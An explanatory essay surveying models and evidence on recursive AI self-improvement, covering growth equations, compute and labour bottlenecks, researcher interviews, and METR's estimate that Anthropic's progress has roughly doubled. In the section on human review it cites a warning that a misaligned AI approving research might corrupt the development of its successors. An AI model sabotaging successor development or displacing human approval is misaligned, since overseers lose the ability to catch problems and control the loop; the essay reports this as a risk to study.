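Rounds of self-improvement lasting half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one year. If they instead last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, even though the rounds become as short as you like. The system's ability then can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain per round. But if the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and ability grows without limit within that time even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

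The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers design the computers they run on, and the first doubling of computer speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, their speed becomes infinite after four years. In practice, factories could not deliver new chips ever faster.

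There is also growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a particular date. For example, the equation

dS/dt = S log S

has the solution S = S₀^(e^t), in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. In the standard model this can't happen, because any r above 1 leads to infinity. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for λ/β, but the two pass 1 at the same point, so the conclusion is the same. Once rounds have a minimum length, growth of this intermediate kind becomes the normal result whenever each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

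Ord finds a different course plausible for AI. Progress would start at the steady exponential pace of human research, then accelerate as AI took over more of the work and the rounds of improvement got shorter. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as AI approached a ceiling.

Ruling out infinite growth therefore does little to rule out very rapid growth. If rounds could never be shorter than a month and each doubled software efficiency, twelve month-long rounds would still bring a 4,096-fold gain in a year. Ord himself stresses that running research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year.

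His results also imply that an explosion is harder to detect. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the process, so it can't be determined from measurements over a limited period. An r above 1 is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but it would also help to know how short the rounds are and how much shorter they can get. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report this.

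### Losses inside the loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into the equation, along with the possibility that part of each improvement goes to waste. He defines a "recursive reproduction number":

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that effect left after testing, review, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if R is above 1, but its effects fade if R is below 1.

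In the standard model, when AI does all the research, a equals λ and σ equals β, so R equals χ times r. With r at 1.4, losing 30% of each gain would lower R to 0.98. The central estimates of r therefore leave little room for losses, such as improvements that work in small models but fail in large ones. People can stay involved without causing such losses if they review and apply the AI's ideas efficiently.

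Burtsev's model also shows why rapid progress is poor evidence of self-amplification. A company that doubles its research spending may move faster without any change in R, and R can pass 1 well before anyone notices an acceleration. Once R exceeds 1, the effect can grow at a rate of at most ln R / τ, where τ is the delay between an improvement and its return as better research. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, an initial advantage takes at least ten months to double, however much research the company does in the meantime.

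Self-amplification can also be temporary. In one version of the model, σ rises towards infinity as AI approaches the limit of what its current paradigm allows. Burtsev sets today's capability at 0 and the limit at 1, and for illustration puts AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. If χa stays at 5 and σ starts at 2, R begins at 2.5 and falls to 1 when capability reaches 0.6. Self-amplification would then end after AGI but before superintelligence. Progress would continue, but each improvement would do less to speed up the next. A new paradigm could raise the limit.

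Self-improvement could sustain itself across two companies even if it couldn't within either one. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.8, and an improvement in either has a further effect of 0.3 on the other, through published papers or staff who change jobs. The combined R is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Greater secrecy would reduce the effect that each laboratory has on the other.

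### Feedback through hardware and money

The rest of the economy also contributes to progress in software research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research at once in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, with advances in one raising productivity in others. Better software can help engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Research also raises economic output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so software research can contribute to an explosion even if its r is below 1.

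In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, output becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that hard-to-automate tasks do not change this result if automation advances quickly enough. Ord's objection applies here, because output cannot become infinite if each round of improvement takes a minimum time. The six-year figure is therefore better read as a sign of strong acceleration than as a date.

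The simulation supports the case for narrow AGI less than it may seem to, because it requires AI to automate 5% of work outside AI research. That share is modest, but the economic feedback also requires investors, factories and customers. Forethought likewise considers sustained acceleration less likely from software, which a narrow AGI would master first, than from hardware. It gives software feedback a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for feedback through better chip technology and about 80% for feedback through producing more chips.

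### What AI researchers think

A September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is the broadest statement of support for taking the argument seriously. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They say there is "a coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion through software alone, that the existing evidence is consistent with it, and that governments should prepare, but they don't predict that an explosion will happen.

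They are most confident about diminishing returns, which they think probably wouldn't prevent an explosion. They find the evidence on computing power mixed, and have no direct evidence on whether slow processes such as long training runs would hold progress back. The range of authors shows that the idea is no longer confined to a few forecasters, but the paper isn't independent confirmation of the growth model, because Eth and Davidson are among the authors and the main calculation uses the estimates of r described above.

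In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each: seven from leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. They found seven of them through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and their own contacts.

Seventeen participants expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research on its own. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, yet 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. These views are compatible, since r could be positive but below 1. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to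 be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones.

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce paradigm-changing ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. A researcher who had left one of the companies said that insiders had seen earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be wrong. To explain the disagreement, one professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and more sceptical participants noted that companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate.

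Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen worried that it would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that society would not adapt in time. These answers don't show how likely they thought an intelligence explosion was, because people can worry about a disaster they consider unlikely.

The study can't show how common these opinions are. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Some came through contacts from an AI safety training programme. A single researcher identified the themes in the interviews, and Claude sorted the participants into the categories used for comparing groups. The study also defined automated research loosely, requiring only that AI contribute meaningfully to the development of leading models, which today's coding agents already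 do.

The interviews took place before most of the recent progress. One company scientist suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours and guessed that reaching it might take another five doublings. In November 2026, METR reported a horizon of about a working week, though on a different set of tasks. Another participant disagreed that self-improvement would begin on a particular day when somebody got it to work, and expected a much more gradual change.

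## Whether compute, experiments and human work would hold the loop back

The growth model in the previous section treats labour as the only input to AI research. Research also takes computing power for experiments, time for training runs, data, and decisions by people. If AI multiplies the labour while the other inputs stay the same, any of them could become a bottleneck.

A bottleneck stops the loop if better AI no longer makes research faster, though progress can continue without that speedup. It only slows the loop if better AI still speeds up research, but by less or after a longer wait.

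### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering and gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is the factor by which that part speeds up. If work that took 90% of research time becomes instant, research as a whole becomes at most 10 times as fast, because the other 10% takes as long as before. If that work becomes 10 times as fast instead, research becomes 5.3 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would therefore speed up research less than twice as much as AI that does its share 10 times as fast.

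The limit given by the law assumes that people go on doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but a laboratory can change how it works. If code cost almost nothing, the laboratory would write more, for example to extract more information from old results before paying for a new experiment.

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a related argument about AI that can complete, about half the time, self-contained engineering tasks that take a person at an AI company eight hours. He gave only a 15% chance that such AI would more than double the speed of overall AI progress. His calculation has three steps:

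1. AI makes research engineers about twice as fast. He thought that more than four times would be hard to reach.
2. Engineering is only part of research labour, and labour is only one input to research. He raised the engineers' speed-up to the power 0.7 to allow for the first point and the result to the power 0.6 for the second, so a doubling becomes 2^0.42, or about 1.3.
3. Software research accounts for at most 65% of AI progress, and larger training runs for most of the rest. The overall speed-up is then about 1.2.

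Greenblatt considered these figures generous, and his central estimate was 1.15. On the generous figures, engineers would have to work about nine times as fast to double overall progress.

By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were not far below the level Greenblatt described. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which is below 2 but far above 1.15. With Greenblatt's generous figures, engineers would have to be nearly six times as fast to produce that speedup. If the estimate is right, he probably gave engineering too little weight or underestimated how much AI can help in ways that don't imitate an engineer. He had attributed about half of his 15% to such help.

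### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe bottlenecks of this kind with a substitution model:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the amount of effective research, L is labour, K is experiment compute, and α is the weight on labour. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either input limits research, however much there is of the other.

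When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With fixed compute and equal weights, research can therefore never exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting pace, however many AI researchers the laboratory adds.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
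| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

Two people can agree on how capable AI will be, how many copies a company can run and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and still expect very different futures if one thinks σ is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 2.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2025) discusses an argument by Epoch AI that uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI concluded that at this value an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If unlimited labour immediately raises research effort fivefold, and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 1, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 1.3 months instead of the recent 4.5. The second takes 2.6 months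 and the third takes 5.2, which is slower than today.

Estimates from factories may be a poor guide to AI research. Davidson notes that economists' estimates, which correspond to values of σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would multiply that ratio by thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that replacing a staff of median researchers with ones as good as the company's best would make progress six times as fast. If that is right, better staff alone would exceed the fivefold limit at σ = 0.7. Davidson thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, though he bases this mainly on his own judgment and conversations with researchers.

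The ceiling also depends on the starting point. A reply to Davidson imagines a world with today's computers and a single, slow AI researcher called Bob. A naive use of the model with σ around 0.7 implies that billions of superintelligent researchers could work only about five times as fast as Bob, yet today's companies already work far faster than that. This fivefold ceiling assumes equal weights on labour and compute, which is reasonable only if the two are about equally scarce at the start. Ho and Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute takes about two thirds of research spending at frontier laboratories. With that weight on compute, the ceiling falls from 5 to 2.6 at σ = 0.7, and from 16 to 5 at σ = 0.8.

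Even without a ceiling, limited compute can prevent acceleration. At σ = 1, if a laboratory increases only its labour, the returns to software research, r, are multiplied by labour's share, which is one third on this estimate. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r then fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold of 1 for acceleration.

### What company data show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and labor are good substitutes. The estimate of σ is the percentage change in compute per employee for each 1% change in the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

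Their first version measures compute in raw calculations and gives σ = 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

The factor x allows for experiments smaller than the full AI model. This version gives σ = −0.10, which is impossible in the economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

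The two versions disagree because they use different prices. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace staff. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly, yet companies also spent a growing share on these experiments, as they would if nothing else could replace them.

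If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is below 1 and software gains do not reduce the compute that experiments need, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Under that condition, human researchers alone could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 data points, one for each company in each year, and many of the wages are rough estimates. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds E constant, although the second version depends most on changes in E. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments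 and 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The first version's estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling on the pace. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 300 times the starting pace, too high to matter much at first.

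Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the question. An AI company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements each group finds. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and measure how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Full-scale tests would cost as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

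*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests the cheaper options of using AI agents in place of human teams, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost no progress but doubling both would add a lot, σ is low.

### More from the same compute

A laboratory with abundant AI labour could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and stop the failing ones early. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. If only one experiment in ten succeeds, running only those that will succeed would make the same compute ten times as productive.

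These gains could be large, although laboratories already make some of them. But each can be made only once. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed value of x, however large, does not change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the ceiling but does not remove it, so x would have to keep growing.

Tests on small models can also mislead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training have become 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. A laboratory that tested only small models would miss part of the gain from some of the best ideas.

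More efficient software is a stronger reply, because the gain continues as long as software improves. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again r above 1.

This reply fails if experiments have to scale with the best model. Better algorithms also let the company train a more capable model on its existing hardware, and if a useful test must use, say, 1% of the compute that goes into that model, the number of tests stays the same. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do.

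The past decade gives some reason to think that limited compute for experiments would not hold the loop back. Davidson observes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. The number of researchers also grew and may have made up for the lost experiments, but extra researchers could not have done so if σ were zero. This is therefore good evidence against the most pessimistic estimate of σ, but weak evidence against a value such as 0.8.

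Some improvements, such as better scaffolds that make an existing model more useful, need little or no experimentation on new models. Davidson argues that a compute bottleneck would have to block every such route to stop progress, because an explosion needs only one. He gives a 10–40% chance that a company could increase its effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Experiment compute is thus the bottleneck most likely to stop the loop early, but only if near-frontier tests are indispensable.

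### Training runs and fresh data

A company can't shorten a three-month training run by hiring more researchers. Suppose each generation of models takes three months of research and then three months of training. If AI made the research instant, each generation would still take three months to train, so progress would only be twice as fast unless each generation also brought a larger gain.

Long training runs would slow the loop without stopping it. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around the delay. A company can keep improving the same model after its main training run, and more efficient training reaches a given ability sooner. If efficiency tripled each year, matching a best model that takes three months to train today would take one month next year. Companies would also have a growing incentive to choose shorter runs, because the methods used in a long run would be out of date before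 it ended.

Data are a more serious problem in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. Verifiable rewards already help with these problems in mathematics, coding and parts of AI research, but biology depends more on slow and expensive laboratory work.

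The effect of a data shortage also depends on where past gains came from. Filtering bad text out of a training set helps only once, because little bad text remains afterwards. It is easier to keep producing new problems whose answers a program can check, and AI can help write them. A data shortage is therefore unlikely to stop the loop in work that can be checked this way, but it could leave AI research well ahead of everything else.

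### Human work and approval

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to build its successors but expects the process to lose efficiency as companies add agents and computing power. He thinks that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to linear than exponential. He gives three reasons.

The first is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In the later stages of training, Lambert says, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model is to keep its other abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the likely result a "growth spurt". Suppose a model's compute is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero,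 the total only halves. The spurt then ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

Lambert's second reason is that each added agent contributes less, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to direct them. He argues that a researcher can manage three or four agents, but that few people could find work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone for 300 or 400. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study mostly refined known techniques, which supports his point about similar ideas. The Navier–Stokes result counts against his point about direction, because he thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem, and OpenAI did roughly that. But OpenAI's staff still guided the search, and the problem was stated exactly, which is not true of most research questions.

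Finally, people decide who gets computing power. Lambert thinks this is a minor obstacle for now, because the improvements that agents make usually cost less than $1 million a day in computing. It would matter more if agents proposed an experiment costing billions of dollars, since he doubts that any company would leave such a decision entirely to AI.

Lambert's argument is stronger against an explosion than against lasting improvement. He accepts that automated engineering permanently raises the speed and scale of experiments, but he sees no simple way for AI to move from running experiments to finding new paradigms.

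*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates how much the remaining human work would limit research. As AI takes over some tasks, people move to the others. If AI can do a share a of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, research can go at most

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times as fast as it would with people alone. Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If it can't make up for it at all, σ is 0, and automating 90% of tasks gives the same tenfold limit as Amdahl's law. The paper uses a value of 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370-fold.

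In this model an explosion can happen even if AI never takes over every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. AI researchers must also produce more per unit of compute, because otherwise a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The paper estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the limit set by human work by 3.45 doublings and the output of AI researchers per unit of compute by 1.07 doublings. Both figures must be above 1 for an explosion, and both are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, and the figure for output per unit of compute was the lower of the two in 80% of them.

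This suggests that human tasks are not the most likely obstacle, but the estimate relies on METR's time horizon and assumes that the tasks AI can't yet do are mainly longer versions of those it can. If choosing a research question is a different kind of problem, the human share will shrink more slowly than estimated. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so the 49% estimate doesn't account for every bottleneck.

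Review and approval differ from the other limits because a company can choose to remove them. If a person needs one hour to approve work that would have taken 20 hours, research can go at most 20 times faster. The company could let another AI approve the work, but Chan and colleagues warn that people would then lose opportunities to find problems, and that a misaligned system might corrupt the development of its successors. A company or government can also make approval stricter, or withhold it, which would stop the loop.

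### Chips and power

A loop that works through software alone runs on the chips a company already has. The company has to divide those chips among experiments, training runs, customers and the AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If experiments are hard to replace, a company would keep most of its chips for them and run far fewer AI researchers than its hardware allows.

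New chips raise the highest possible pace of research. In the substitution model, tripling the compute triples it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If experiment compute grows at this rate, σ is below 1 and software gains don't reduce the compute that experiments need, then once labour is abundant, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at r times that of compute. With r at 1, software efficiency would improve 3.3-fold a year, close to the threefold improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate for recent years. Full automation of research would then bring a sudden jump, followed by progress at roughly the present pace.

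That pace would then depend on how fast companies could build data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. Electricity, investors' money or the size of the economy could also limit the pace. A shortage of new chips would not stop a loop that improves software on existing hardware, but it would slow all further progress if experiments were already the bottleneck.

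## How strong the loop has been measured to be

In the autumn of 2026, METR looked for such bottlenecks inside Anthropic. According to the extracts Zvi quotes, it saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold the company back over the next 12 months. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, so it isn't confident in this conclusion, and even if there are no bottlenecks, the loop may still be weak.

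The amount of work that AI does is a poor guide to the loop's strength. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic figure that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the next Claude won't necessarily arrive eight times sooner. The loop's strength depends on how many times faster capabilities improve because of AI help, and on whether that factor keeps growing. If it rises to 2 and stays there, the company makes two years of progress every year, whereas if each new model raises it further, progress accelerates. It takes more than one measurement of the pace to distinguish these cases.

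### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study its internal data while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. As in its other work, METR accepted free use of the models but no payment. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

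The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

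METR's figure depends heavily on three models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes the newest models. When METR varied its method, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is presumably an artefact.

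METR's overall estimate, a doubling with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, applies only to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

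Even a doubling would be early compared with recent forecasts. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave a median of 8%.

METR's best guess is that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted.

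Ruling out other causes is the weakest part of the assessment, because it works only if the list of causes is complete. New training methods can change the pace of progress for a long time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, although AI could do little research in 2024. METR's comparison period begins at about that date, so its doubling is in addition to the earlier acceleration.

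Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The interviews suggest a smaller effect, with AI mainly assisting researchers and making few contributions entirely by itself.

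Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. According to Rodriguez, the cuts include most of the reasoning behind the 80%. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster and so make the risks worse. That may be true, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR's own staff did not fully agree.

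### Whether Anthropic's own figures conflict with METR's

Anthropic had consistently reported a smaller effect. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident of this because models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. In September, according to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more.

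The figures are compatible, because METR's 2 covers every cause of the acceleration and Anthropic's concern AI help. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. AI is then multiplying it by

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7,

the factor that Lifland and colleagues use in their forecasts. Applying the same 80% to METR's whole range of 1.3 to 3 gives factors from about 1.2 to 2.1. METR's central figures therefore imply that AI help alone had not quite doubled the pace by October, although it might have.

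*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the risk report Anthropic published in August with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had not yet sped up research "by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. "Below 2" was defensible, but "roughly 2" would have told readers more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

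The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the November assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic told investors that month that it had met the test, but it based this on expected acceleration, so the statement doesn't settle whether AI help had already doubled the pace.

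### OpenAI's "High" rating

On 17 November OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with a joint safety assessment, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The assessment rates Astra "High" for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026) and Sol below that level. Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released outside the company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

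The rating is evidence that the model is a useful research assistant, but it doesn't measure a loop. OpenAI uses a set of evaluations to decide whether a model reaches that level, and the two models got different ratings even though the company's overall pace of research was the same for both. A company whose progress had doubled, as METR thinks Anthropic's has, could remain at "High", because OpenAI's scale has no step between that level and the fivefold pace of "Critical".

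### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues published in September 2026, estimates the strength of the loop itself. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three steps:

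G = r × u × k

Here r is the returns to software research, u is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch index, and k is the number of points gained when algorithms become e (about 2.7) times as efficient. If G is above 1, progress accelerates even if the company adds no people or hardware. If G is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one.

Cunningham and colleagues take their inputs from published estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each about tripled every year, so they set r at 1. They estimate k at 6.5 from the relation between models' scores and their training compute. G then exceeds 1 if each index point adds more than about 15% to research effort (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

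Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 index points. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort.

To estimate what AI has achieved so far, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive at the end, the average in an Anthropic staff survey. This gives

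u = ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09,

or 9% more research effort per point. G is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Research effort doubled every 8 points, when sustaining the loop would have required a doubling every 4.5.

They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and it applies to engineers' productivity, not to research as a whole. If salaries account for a third of research costs, as one estimate they cite suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)). The table shows how much this and other assumptions change the answer.

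| Change to the inputs | Extra effort per index point | Loop strength G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 0.56 |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
| Labour is a third, and its productivity only doubled | 1.5% | 0.09 |
| Algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year | 9% | 1.2 |
| The whole gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 17% | 1.1 |

The fourth row uses the highest estimate of algorithmic progress that they list, which covers all stages of training. This estimate would put the loop above the threshold, but it is hard to reconcile with k = 6.5. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and training compute fourfold, that k would imply a gain of about 24 index points a year, whereas the best models have gained about 15. Lowering k to fit the observed pace brings G back down to about 0.7.

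The last row is harder to dismiss, because a two-year average hides any recent change, and coding agents helped far more at the end of the period than at the beginning. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return is probably rising, but that they have almost no direct evidence about its size. The polls at Anthropic also suggest a rising return, since self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If those reports are accurate, the doubling would meet the condition if the two models were less than 4.5 points apart. But the polls are weak evidence, and if labour is a third of research effort, productivity would have to rise eightfold over those 4.5 points to meet it.

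The estimate also depends on treating better algorithms and more hardware as interchangeable. If the best algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, as the transformer did, k would be lower and a loop that runs on software alone would be weaker.

### Why a doubling doesn't imply an explosion

METR's doubling may seem to contradict a loop strength of 0.56, but it doesn't. Suppose staff and hardware grow steadily and AI feedback has strength G. In the simplest version of the model, software progress settles at

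1 / (1 − G)

times the pace it would have without the feedback. A value of 0.5 is enough for a permanent doubling, and 0.67 for a tripling. If growing training compute also makes AI a better researcher, even a weaker loop would do. On the growth rates in Anthropic's example, where hardware provides half of all progress, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double. So a loop well short of sustaining itself could produce everything METR observed.

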